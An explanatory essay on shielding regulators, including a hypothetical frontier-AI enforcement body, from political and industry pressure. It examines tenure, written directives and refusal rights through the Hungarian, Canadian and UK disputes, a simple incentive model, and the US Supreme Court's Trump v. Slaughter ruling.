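# Protecting AI regulators from government and industry pressure: tenure, written directives and the right to refuse

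## What it means for a regulator to be independent

Regulatory independence is a public authority's freedom to apply the law to firms without direction from politicians or the firms themselves. Competition authorities, financial supervisors, drug regulators and energy regulators all have some of it. Such authorities once existed mainly in the United States and a few fields such as finance. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), they are now common in every country and in many areas of policy.

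Governments and companies still press these authorities to drop a case, approve a product or remove an official who will not go along. Three legal safeguards are meant to protect individual officials from this pressure. Protected tenure is a fixed term of office that a government can end early only on grounds named in law. A written-directive rule makes an instruction binding only if the person giving it puts it in writing, and some versions also require publication. A right to refuse lets an official decline an instruction that would break the law (refusal for illegality) or that the official believes is seriously wrong even if it is lawful (refusal of conscience). The question of who should have these protections now extends to the bodies that test and supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

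An enforcement body is a public authority that applies a law to particular firms by investigating them, licensing them, issuing orders or imposing fines. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a similar definition and adds that the integrity of a regulator's decisions is so important because the regulator has legal power over others. An institute that only publishes advice or runs voluntary tests is not an enforcement body, although a minister may be just as keen to change its findings.

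### Independent of whom

A regulator can be independent of the minister but controlled by industry, or the reverse. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* therefore separates independence from regulated firms, from the public and from politicians. It defines political independence as the degree to which an agency makes its daily decisions without interference from politicians and without considering their preferences. Because the definition includes preferences, an official who guesses what the minister wants and acts on that guess has lost some independence, even if nobody gave an order.

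In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the "complete independence" EU law required of data protection authorities meant freedom from instructions and pressure from the state as well as from the firms they supervised. German states had kept the authorities that supervised private firms under government scrutiny, and Germany argued that these authorities had to be independent only of those firms. One of the court's reasons for disagreeing was that a state government might favour companies that matter to the local economy. The court also held that the mere risk of political influence did harm, because an authority might show "prior compliance" with what it knew its overseers preferred.

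Independence from the legislature is more awkward, because the legislature writes the law that the enforcement body applies. Usually it means only that parliament does not decide cases. EU energy law goes further. White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* explains that a 2021 judgment, again against Germany, requires the national energy regulator to be independent of the legislature as well as the government. Politicians may still choose who runs the body. In a Slovak case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-378/19* (2020) found that the government's power to appoint and dismiss the energy regulator's president was not in itself a breach.

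Independence from industry is the opposite of regulatory capture, in which a regulator favours the interests of the firms it regulates over those of the public. A regulator can be independent of government and still be captured. The OECD cites work by the economists Gual and Trillas, who found more independent agencies in markets with larger incumbent firms. They suggested that such firms might expect a regulator to be easier to co-opt once it was independent of government. This explanation of the firms' motives is conjecture, but it is reason enough to check the two kinds of independence separately.

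### On paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from outside direction that the law gives a regulator. Actual independence is the extent to which the regulator decides without outside direction in practice. Researchers assess formal independence from statutes, looking at how long the head's term is, who appoints and dismisses the head, who can overturn the regulator's decisions, and where its money comes from. They assess actual independence from evidence of behaviour, such as how often people move between the regulator and the industry, how partisan the nominations are, and how much politicians influence the budget.

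A regulator's formal independence can differ from its actual independence. When Gilardi and Maggetti compared 16 European regulators, the German financial supervisor appeared more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecoms regulator less. Across the group, formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Sixteen regulators are too few to settle how the two relate, but the comparison suggests that reading the statute is not enough to judge a regulator's independence. Work on AI regulation is also limited to written rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses what the policies of seven countries and the European Union provide on paper, and expressly leaves enforcement success aside.

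### Single cases and general policy

A government sets policy when it tells a competition authority to pay more attention to digital markets, but it decides a case when it tells the authority to let a particular merger through. EU law separates the two in *Article 4 Independence*, a provision of its 2019 statute on national competition authorities. The authorities' staff may not seek or take instructions from a government or anyone else when they apply EU competition law, but governments may issue general policy rules that do not concern sector inquiries or specific enforcement proceedings. A European Commission report on EU Monitor calls this "operational independence".

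*Independence of Competition Authorities* describes an example from 2019, when the European Commission prohibited Siemens from taking over Alstom's rail business although the German and French governments publicly backed the merger. Both governments could argue for different merger rules, but they could not order the Commission to approve the deal.

In practice, the roles of regulator and ministry can overlap, and the OECD treats some overlap as unavoidable. It reports that Norway's transport and communications ministry, which hears appeals against the communications regulator, overturned three of the regulator's decisions between 2013 and 2015. It also reports that British ministers felt the energy regulator, Ofgem, had taken on matters that were theirs to handle when it published a study that found a possible problem with the security of electricity supply.

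### A telephone call

In a hypothetical case, an official at an enforcement body tests a frontier AI model before its release and finds that it fails a statutory safety threshold. On Wednesday, someone from a minister's office calls and tells the official to clear the model by Friday. The caller gives no reason and sends nothing in writing.

The call is a directive, an instruction from a minister, president or superior telling an enforcement body or its official what to do. (EU law also uses the word for a type of legislation.) It has force because the government can back it with other measures. The minister may be able to dismiss the head of the body or have the official moved. The government can cut next year's budget, and 88% of the regulators that the OECD surveyed are funded annually, which leaves them more exposed than multi-year funding would. It can also merge the body with another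 or ask parliament to take away its powers. If the ministry controls publication, the public may never learn of the failed test.

Informal contact between governments and regulators is hard to measure. A 2015 OECD survey covered 48 economic regulators in 26 countries, mostly in energy, telecoms, transport and water. Asked how the government makes its preferred decision known, 30 said through public consultations, five through statements in the media, four through informal contact and two through official letters. The OECD considers informal contact potentially the strongest form of pressure because it escapes public scrutiny. Four is probably an undercount, since the regulators were describing their own dealings with their own governments. Regulators can more easily answer pressure applied in public. In 2011, the French energy minister announced that users would pay nothing for smart meters,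 which was a matter for the regulator to decide. The regulator's chairman replied publicly that the minister had no authority over it.

The company that built the model has its own ways in:

- It can lobby the body, or run a media campaign against the decision and even against the body's right to make it.
- It can offer jobs. Eighteen regulators in the survey placed no restriction on professional staff who leave for the industry, while twelve had cooling-off periods of one to three years, mostly for senior managers.
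- It controls information. The company holds the model, the test records and the engineers who understand them, and it can answer questions slowly or narrowly.
- It can sue. Judicial review is a legitimate way to contest a decision, but an expensive one, and a body with little money for lawyers may think twice before it decides against a firm with plenty.
- It can go over the regulator's head to ministers and members of parliament.

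The OECD finds this last route more troubling than direct lobbying. It may well explain the telephone call, with the company ringing the minister, whose office then rang the official. In that case, a register of the regulator's meetings with lobbyists would not reveal the company's influence, because no lobbyist met the regulator.

### Four kinds of instruction

How the official ought to respond depends on what the caller is really asking for.

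- An unlawful instruction orders what the law forbids. If the statute bars the release of any model that fails the threshold, an order to clear it is unlawful whatever the reason behind it.
- An instruction can be lawful but improperly motivated. Suppose the statute allows a temporary waiver at the official's discretion, and the minister wants one because the company has promised a data centre in her constituency.
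- An instruction can be lawful but unwise. The minister wants the same waiver because she sincerely believes that the model will help hospitals this winter, and she has misjudged the risk.
- Legitimate policy direction applies to everyone. The minister publishes guidance that the body should decide all applications within thirty days, or asks parliament to change the threshold.

An official can check an order against the statute to see whether it is unlawful. It is much harder to tell a corrupt request for a waiver from a merely foolish one, because both ask for the same signature and the official is not told the real reason. A right to refuse illegal orders therefore covers only part of the problem. Requiring directives in writing helps with some of the rest, since a minister who must sign an order may later have to explain it. Honest but unwise instructions are different because elected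 governments are entitled to make policy mistakes. The dispute over independence is about whether that entitlement extends to individual cases.

### An incentive model

A small model shows where each safeguard acts. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it measures nothing.

The minister gives an improper instruction when its benefit to her, *B*, exceeds the chance of exposure, *p*, times the penalty if it comes out, *F*:

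*B* > *p* × *F*

The official complies when the chance of dismissal for refusing, *d*, times the loss that dismissal brings, *L*, exceeds the cost of complying, *C*. That cost includes the official's conscience, professional reputation and legal risk:

*d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a minister's office would gain 10 units from calling a regulator to press for a model's clearance, and has a 5% chance of a 100-unit penalty for doing so. The expected penalty is 5 units, less than the gain, so the office makes the call. Suppose the official who takes the call has a 40% chance of losing 50 units by refusing, and would lose 8 by clearing the model. The expected loss from refusing is 20 units, more than the loss from clearing the model, so the official clears it.

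| Safeguard | What changes | New comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected tenure | *d* falls from 40% to 10% | 5 against a cost of 8 | The official refuses |
| Written-directive rule | *p* rises from 5% to 25% | Benefit of 10 against 25 | The minister does not give the instruction |
| Right to refuse | *d* falls from 40% to 20%, *C* rises from 8 to 12 | 10 against a cost of 12 | The official refuses |

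In the last row, *C* rises because an official with a right to refuse can no longer claim to have had no choice. Without that rise, the expected loss of 10 would still exceed 8, and the official would comply. Protected tenure usually belongs to the head of the body, so it helps the official who took the call only if the head protects that official from dismissal.

The two inequalities also affect each other. The minister gains nothing from an order that the official ignores. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of compliance, her expected benefit drops from 10 to 4, below the expected penalty of 5, and she no longer has reason to make the call. Protecting officials can therefore deter ministers from giving such orders, as well as help officials refuse them.

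Requiring written orders can also make an official more likely to obey, because a signed order shifts the blame to the minister. If *C* falls from 8 to 4 as a result, even the official with protected tenure complies, since 5 exceeds 4. The rule deters ministers who fear exposure, but it may make obedience easier when a minister is willing to sign.

The decision model does not yet account for two kinds of pressure. First, an official may comply before anyone calls, which leaves no request to record, expose or refuse. Second, a job offer rewards compliance instead of punishing refusal. Adding a reward worth 5 raises the protected official's incentive to comply from 5 to 10. This exceeds the 8 weighing against compliance, so the official approves the AI model after all. Cooling-off periods can reduce that reward, but tenure, written directives and the right to refuse do not.

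### The case for independence and the case against

The oldest argument for independence is that it makes a government's promises believable. A government may sincerely promise stable and fair rules, then find it convenient to break the promise before an election, so it hands the decision to a body outside its direct control. The usual example is the central bank. As Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, a president in direct command of the Federal Reserve might overstimulate the economy before each election. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, gives a more self-interested motive: a government that expects to lose office may delegate so that its successors cannot easily undo its policy.

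The pattern in Europe fits this argument. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators of utilities, where governments needed to attract private investors, have significantly more formal independence than regulators of food safety, medicines or the environment. A body that clears frontier models would belong with the safety regulators, which have tended to get weaker protection. The argument from promises still applies, but in this case the public is promised that a model on the market has passed the test.

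Expertise is another reason for independence. A body that hires on merit and keeps politics out of its staff's work should judge technical evidence better than a minister's office working to a short deadline. A third reason is equal treatment of firms. The OECD stresses this for markets where the state owns one of the competitors, but it applies just as well where one company has better access to the minister than its rival.

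The standard objection to independence is that it takes power away from people whom voters can remove. Germany argued in the data protection case that officials who interfere with the rights of citizens and companies must answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the electorate, and that an independent authority breaks this chain. The Court of Justice of the European Communities replied that parliament can still define the authority's powers and require it to report, parliament or the government can appoint its managers, and the courts can review what it does. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) likens regulators to judges and sports referees but says they must stay accountable and keep talking to industry, consumers and government.

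A more practical reply to the democratic objection is that politicians should direct policy openly and in general terms, while the enforcement body decides individual cases alone. A minister who thinks the AI threshold is too strict can try to change it for every company, in public, and take the criticism. Until the threshold is changed, a model that fails it still fails. This answers most of the objection, because the minister loses only the power to make private exceptions, which voters could not have judged anyway.

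Separating policy from individual decisions is hardest where people disagree about which decisions count as policy. The 2021 judgment on the German energy regulator concerned, among other things, how to calculate network charges. After the judgment, the law firm Becker Büttner Held warned of a "super-agency" that would largely set its own law and then apply it, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. The same disagreement can also favour the minister. A general rule for all models above a certain size may cover only one company's product in the year it appears, and the minister can then present an instruction about that company as policy.

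## Protected tenure for the head of a regulator

A minister who cannot change a regulator's decision may try to replace the regulator's head, and protected tenure makes that harder. The argument for it rests on three claims: that instructions work because officials fear dismissal, that officials without that fear will decide on the law and the evidence, and that the benefit of such decisions outweighs the harm when a government cannot remove a poor head. Disputes in Hungary, Canada and the United Kingdom give some reason to doubt each claim, though they also show what happens when tenure is weak.

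### The parts of tenure

Tenure is several rules, and a statute can contain some of them without the others.

The length of the term determines how often a government chooses the head. If the term is longer than the time between elections, a new government may have to work with someone it did not pick. Staggering board members' terms so that they end in different years has a similar effect, because one government cannot replace most of the members at once. Protection weakens when many terms end together. The ministry appoints the merger panel at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported in January 2025 that 11 of the panel's 33 members were due to leave that year.

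A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, and a single term removes that reason. Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, members of the merger panel at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) serve for up to eight years and can return only to finish a case they have already begun. But the CMA's chair can serve again.

Under a for-cause removal rule, a government can dismiss the head of a regulator only on stated grounds. If those grounds are narrow enough, they rule out dismissal over an unwelcome decision. Incapacity is hard to stretch to cover such a decision, but "failure to carry out duties" is easier, because a minister could argue that a head who will not hurry an approval has failed in a duty.

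Who decides whether a ground for dismissal exists matters as much as the grounds themselves. If a parliament or a court decides, the minister has to persuade it before the head can be dismissed, whereas if the minister decides, the head has to rely on a court afterwards. Requiring notice and a hearing makes the government give its reasons before the dismissal, while the head can still answer them. Court review prevents a government from dismissing the head merely by asserting that a ground exists, although a ruling that arrives years later may not restore the head to office.

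Protecting the head's pay prevents a government from forcing the head out by cutting their salary. The chair of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority lacks this protection because the business secretary sets the chair's pay.

The table gives the rules that applied at the time of each dispute. They come from the same Act and from two judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014) and the Federal Court's *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009).

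| Post | Term | Second term | Grounds for early removal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian data protection supervisor, until 2011 | 6 years | Once | Conflict of interest, over 90 days of incapacity or neglect, faults in the asset declaration, a proven offence | Parliament, by two-thirds |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 5 years | Allowed | No longer meets the conditions for the job, serious misconduct | Court of Justice, at the request of an EU institution |
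| Permanent member, Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Up to 5 years | Allowed | Cause | Cabinet |
| President of the same commission | None stated | Allowed | None needed | Cabinet |
| Chair of the CMA | Up to 5 years | Allowed | Incapacity, misbehaviour, failure to carry out duties | Business secretary |

On paper, the Hungarian supervisor had some of the strongest protection in the table.

### Hungary abolishes an office

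András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008. His six-year term should have run until September 2014, but he had to leave on 31 December 2011. Hungary did not rely on any of the grounds for removal. A new constitution came into force the next day, with a transitional provision that ended his term, and a new statute replaced his office with a national data protection authority. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed someone else to head it for nine years.

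Jóri had conducted high-profile investigations into the government's handling of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. TASZ (2011), a Hungarian civil liberties group, complained to the European Commission that the government was also replacing the heads of other institutions early, mostly by changing the law. It named the election committee and the broadcasting regulator. TASZ was campaigning against these changes, and the EU judges did not examine the government's motives.

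The European Commission's case against Hungary was about the early end of the authority head's term. Hungary replied that EU law required independence only in how an authority carried out its tasks. It argued that as long as the authority took no instructions, it mattered little who headed it or whether the previous head had finished his term. It also argued that a state free to redesign its institutions must be free to replace the people who ran them.

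The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that freedom from instructions is necessary, but that the threat of early removal could still lead to the "prior compliance" it had warned of in the German data protection case. A state may reorganise its regulator, but it must arrange for the incumbent to serve out the term. The court also found that the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one and had taken over its files.

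In the case, the European Commission accepted that states could choose the length of the term, so a government that wants a compliant head can presumably choose a short one. The ruling came on 8 April 2014, less than six months before Jóri's original term would have ended. Hungary had argued that it could remedy the breach only by dismissing his successor, which would repeat it. The judges answered that how to comply was a separate question. Privacy Laws & Business took the ruling to imply that Jóri should return to office, but the judgment only declared the breach and ordered Hungary to pay costs.

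The European Commission complained that Hungary's new law offered too many ways to end the new head's term early, and Hungary amended the law in April 2012.

### Canada demotes a president

In one real case, a Canadian minister called the head of the country's nuclear regulator. Linda Keen had been president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, since January 2001. The commission licensed a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that produced isotopes for medical diagnosis and treatment. Its operator was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. The licence required two cooling pumps to be connected to an emergency power supply. A routine shutdown in November 2007 revealed that they were not connected.

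The operator proposed restarting with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would need a change to the licence, a safety case and a hearing. On Saturday 8 December, the minister of natural resources, Gary Lunn, held a conference call with Keen and others and asked for an immediate hearing to approve a restart. Keen told him she was still waiting for the operator's application and could hold a quick hearing once it arrived.

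Three days later, the government gave the commission a written directive to consider the health of patients who depended on isotopes. That afternoon it introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps. The bill became law the next day.

On 27 December, Lunn wrote to Keen that he doubted her judgement and was considering removing her as president. She replied that he had not accused her of any misconduct, and she asked for an independent review. On 15 January 2008, the cabinet removed her from the presidency but kept her on as a member of the commission, at about the same salary. She challenged the decision in court and resigned as a member that September.

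The government's complaint had some substance. According to World Nuclear News's *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, the government argued that the shutdown threatened a health crisis and that the commission could have acted on its own initiative. The commission could amend a licence without an application, though Keen held that the law required strict compliance with the licence. But parliament had authorised the restart a month before the cabinet removed her, so her removal was not needed to get the reactor running.

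The court case depended on the terms of Keen's presidency. In Canada, a person who holds office "during good behaviour" can be removed only for cause. A person who holds office "at pleasure" can be removed without cause, although the government must give notice and a chance to respond. The nuclear statute gave the commission's members tenure during good behaviour but did not mention the president's tenure. Under a general Canadian statute on interpretation, an appointment is at pleasure unless the law or the appointment itself provides otherwise. Keen's appointment document expressly made her a member during good behaviour and president at pleasure.

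Justice Roger Hughes of the Federal Court therefore ruled against her in April 2009. He found that Lunn's letter and the opportunity to reply had given her all the procedure she was entitled to, and that the court could not question the cabinet's statement that it had carefully considered her reply. Hughes also relied on *Houle v. Canada*, a 1987 decision that let the government remove the vice-chairman of an immigration board from that post, though he stayed on the board as a member.

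Keen's dismissal was lawful under the tenure she had as president, but Hughes said it would have been unfair if she had held the presidency during good behaviour. He said that the government had not adequately explained what she had done wrong, that her letter had answered any suggestion of bad behaviour, and that the lack of further discussion or an independent inquiry was clearly unfair. He also asked why ministers had kept her as a member if they thought her behaviour was not good enough for a president, since members also had to meet the standard of good behaviour.

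### The UK accepts a resignation

Marcus Bokkerink became chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in September 2022 for a five-year term. On 21 January 2025, the British government announced in *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) that the business secretary had accepted his resignation. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business, became interim chair. In the announcement, the government praised Bokkerink's work, promised him another public role and linked the change of chair to its push for growth, but mentioned none of the statutory grounds for removal.

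Other accounts make the resignation look less voluntary. The BBC reported that ministers had ousted Bokkerink because the CMA had not convinced them that it was focused enough on growth. Government sources told the BBC that they wanted to send a signal while ministers were seeking investment at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In Davos, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" and had believed he should make way for someone who shared the government's mission, according to Alliance News's *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). A year later, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Gurr that Bokkerink had been "effectively removed".

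However, Bokkerink formally resigned, so the government never had to show incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out duties. A disagreement over strategy is hard to fit under any of these grounds.

This case is weaker evidence of interference with enforcement than the Canadian one. Ministers were unhappy with the CMA's general approach, which they are entitled to influence, and these accounts do not describe an order to decide a particular case. Gurr told the committee that nobody had interfered with individual decisions in his first 12 months, although he was applying for the permanent job at the time. Byrne pointed out that the CMA had blocked no mergers over the previous year. Gurr replied that it had blocked one in 2024 and one already in 2026. These numbers are too small to tell whether the change of chair made a difference.

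Gurr served as interim chair for 13 months before the government gave him a five-year term, announced in *Doug Gurr confirmed as the new Chair of the CMA* (2026). openDemocracy reported that the committee found him competent and independent enough for the post but criticised the government for considering only one candidate. The department rejected the criticism. Even if Gurr behaved impeccably, a long interim appointment weakens the holder's position, because the ministers whom the regulator may disappoint are also choosing the permanent head.

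### Ways around tenure

A government that cannot dismiss a head has several other options, and some are easier to block than others.

- **Abolish the post.** A statute can require any reorganisation to carry the head over to the new body for the rest of the term. A later parliament can repeal that statute, so the rule is stronger when it rests on a higher law, as it did in Hungary's case.
- **Demote the chair.** One sentence can prevent this, by giving the chair's role the same protection as membership. Canada's parliament passed its nuclear statute ten years after *Houle*, so the drafters could have known how a court would read their silence.
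- **Leave seats empty.** Suppose a board has seven seats and needs four members present to make a decision. If the government leaves four seats vacant as terms expire, the board can decide nothing, although nobody has lost a job early. Staggering slows this down but does not stop a patient government. A statute can let members stay until their successors arrive, or pass the appointment to someone else after a deadline.
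- **Refuse a second term.** Hungary raised this in its own defence. If the fear of early removal damages independence, it argued, so does the hope of reappointment or another public post. That was a poor reason for ending Jóri's term, but it is a fair criticism of renewable terms, and the court did not answer it.
- **Obtain a resignation.** This is the hardest to prevent, since officials must be free to leave. A statute could require a departing head to explain the departure to parliament, though a head who has accepted another public post may not want to say much.

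Time limits on interim appointments would also help. Canada's nuclear statute has a partial version. If the presidency is vacant, the commission can choose a stand-in for up to 90 days, or longer with cabinet approval. The limit prevents the commission from choosing its own long-term leader, but it does not force the cabinet to appoint one.

### How far the argument holds

The first claim, that fear of dismissal makes instructions effective, does not hold for everyone. Keen could lose the presidency at any time, and she still insisted on an application and a hearing. Jóri investigated a government whose allies could rewrite the law on his office. But these cases cannot show how often the threat succeeds, because they became public when somebody resisted or was forced out, and an official who quietly gives way leaves no judgment to read. A dismissal may also affect the next head more than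 the one who lost the job.

The claim that a secure official will decide according to the law is weaker. Peers (2014), commenting on the Hungarian ruling, notes that a supervisor may worry about finding work after the term ends. The government might refuse to employ someone who had displeased it, or press private firms not to. Firms might also avoid hiring that person without being asked. Tenure does not prevent this, and a longer term only postpones it. Job security also does not give officials good judgement or remove their political preferences.

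It is also unclear whether the gain outweighs the harm. Bokkerink argued after his departure that investors "put a price on the risk of political intervention", as City AM's *Ousted CMA chair Bokkerink defends tenure* reported. He was defending his own record, but Gurr similarly told the committee that businesses planning 10 to 30 years ahead need stable and predictable rules. If they are right, a government that replaces a regulator's head to encourage investment may discourage some of it. Neither estimated how large this effect would be.

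But tenure protects a bad head as firmly as a good one. The usual grounds for removal cover neglect and misconduct but not poor judgement, which was Lunn's complaint in Keen's case. Regulatory capture is even harder to deal with, because a head who sincerely sees every question as the industry does may have broken no rule.

One safeguard is to let the government request the head's removal but have another body decide. The Court of Justice could remove the European Data Protection Supervisor for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. That ground is broad, and it would be risky to let a minister apply it. The Court is a safer choice because it has less to gain from the vacancy. However, a court is likely to be slow, and a bad head can do damage in the meantime. A parliament may be quicker and has a democratic mandate, but even requiring a two-thirds vote gives little protection when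 the governing party holds two-thirds of the seats.

Another option is to give the head a single, non-renewable term. The public then knows when a poor head will leave, and the head cannot win a second term by doing favours for ministers. But the head will soon need another job and may look for it in the industry. A long term reduces that problem but keeps a poor head in place for longer. Just after pushing out the previous head, Hungary's government chose his successor, at a new authority, for a nine-year term.

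On balance, the case for tenure is good where courts can review the regulator's decisions and a board shares power with the head, because a bad decision can then be corrected without dismissing the head. The case is much weaker where one person decides alone and nobody can appeal, since tenure would leave the public with no remedy until the term ended.

### Who is protected when the minister calls

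If the official who takes the hypothetical telephone call about the failed AI model heads the regulator and has well-drafted tenure, the threat of dismissal is much weaker, because the head can refuse and still be in office the following week. The minister can ask parliament to permit the release, as Canada's government did with the reactor, but she then has to defend it in public.

Protected tenure for the head of a regulator does not cover the person who ran the test. At the CMA, the three statutory grounds for removal protect the authority's members. But the chief executive holds that post as a member of staff, on terms set by the business secretary, and the authority sets the terms of other staff with government approval. Gurr told the committee that the chair is not necessarily involved in decisions on specific cases, so the people with the strongest tenure may have little to do with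 the decision that the minister wants to change.

As in the incentive model, the head's tenure helps the tester only if the head protects the tester from dismissal. A head who has already agreed to help the minister can instead order the tester to sign. Because that head also has tenure, the tester may face such pressure for years.

An interim head hoping for the permanent post has still less protection, as does an outside expert on a short contract. Even a permanent head's security of tenure depends on whether the legislature has the power to grant it, which was the question before the US Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

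## How far the US Constitution allows protected tenure

Congress can no longer give protected tenure to the heads of most federal enforcement bodies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without cause. The same day, the Court upheld protected tenure for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The FTC ruling would probably apply to a federal AI regulator with power to license or fine companies. Congress can still make interference harder in other ways, and the ruling does not bind the states.

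### The 1935 precedent

Until then, the leading case was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one of them, William Humphrey, two years into his term without naming a cause, after Humphrey refused to resign. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it had held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The Court now reasoned that a postmaster's work was purely executive, whereas the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts by investigating, reporting and filling in the details of a general law. Congress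 later protected the heads of dozens of agencies in the same way.

Humphrey's case protected regulators from the president, but it may also have protected a regulator who was too close to industry. In a separate opinion in *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Humphrey seemed to owe his post to party loyalty, and perhaps to close connections with timber interests that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

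### The argument from Article II

In March 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults that the statute lists as grounds for removal. A district court followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case.

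Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can do that alone, so the president needs subordinates. In Roberts's view, they use the president's power, not their own, and voters can hold the president responsible for what subordinates do only if he can dismiss them.

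The Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment, so Roberts relied heavily on history. In 1789, the first Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new government departments. The House deleted a clause that made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The House substituted wording that assumed the president already had that power. Roberts concluded that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot limit it.

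He also denied that independence takes politics out of regulation. He argued that an agency that does not answer to the president tends to answer more to Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in this case. An AI regulator that the White House could not control would still depend on congressional committees for its budget, and AI companies can lobby those committees too.

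### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the 1789 debate differently. She wrote that the House was deciding whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss an official, not whether Congress could limit the reasons for dismissal. She added that nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees, including some who broadly support the majority's view of presidential power. Roberts replied that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot limit the removal power, just as it cannot limit the pardon power.

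Sotomayor added that the British Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss officials, so the framers of the Constitution need not have thought that "executive power" included an unlimited right to dismiss. Since 1887, Congress and presidents of both parties had set up commissions whose members were protected from dismissal. She would have let Congress and the president decide whether to give members that protection.

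Her case is strong on what happened in 1789 but weaker on *Humphrey's Executor*. In 1935 the Court said that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It abandoned that description decades before *Slaughter*, and neither Slaughter nor the dissenters tried to revive it. They defended the result by arguing that some executive officials should also be able to act impartially, which is a reasonable view of government but differs from the Court's reasoning in 1935.

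The justices also disagreed about how much tenure had achieved. Sotomayor pointed out that presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and that its priorities had changed between administrations. But other safeguards depended on tenure. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, and a president can defeat that rule's purpose by dismissing everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

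Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress has given agencies power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. A company that has fallen out with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he wrote, but then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. An AI company could likewise be favoured one year and punished the next.

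Gorsuch also noted that the laws governing the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission do not formally protect commissioners from removal. Both agencies had generally still had some independence in practice, apparently because presidents and courts assumed that they were protected. After *Slaughter*, a president has little reason to keep making that assumption.

### What counts as executive power

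Under Roberts's test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. His examples were the FTC's powers to make rules with the force of law, to investigate companies and decide cases against them in-house, and to sue in federal court for penalties and refunds.

An AI regulator that could license models, order changes or impose fines would be doing the same kind of work. Suppose the call about the failed model comes to the regulator's head from the White House this time. The head can refuse to clear the model, but the president can then dismiss them that afternoon. A statute that allowed dismissal only for neglect or misconduct would almost certainly not protect the head.

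A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better argument. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI testing institute that reported to Congress and could not order anyone to do anything might fit that description. No court has decided the point, and there are reasons for caution:

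- Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined most of the majority opinion, did not join the part that left this question open.
- Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies that the president would probably come to control.
- An institute inside an executive department would find it harder to claim that it worked for Congress.
- Testing can turn into enforcement. If a company may not release a model until the institute passes it, a court could well treat the test result as an order.

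The majority did not decide whether Congress may protect the tenure of judges on specialist courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Congress might therefore try to set up an AI tribunal whose judges have secure terms and hear appeals against the regulator's decisions. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could justify an exception for such courts, because the Court also treats judging by executive agencies as executive power.

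### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025, Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that he was removing her over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause", which the statute does not define. Cook sued and stayed in office under a court order. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave that order in place. Roberts again wrote the opinion, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters joined him.

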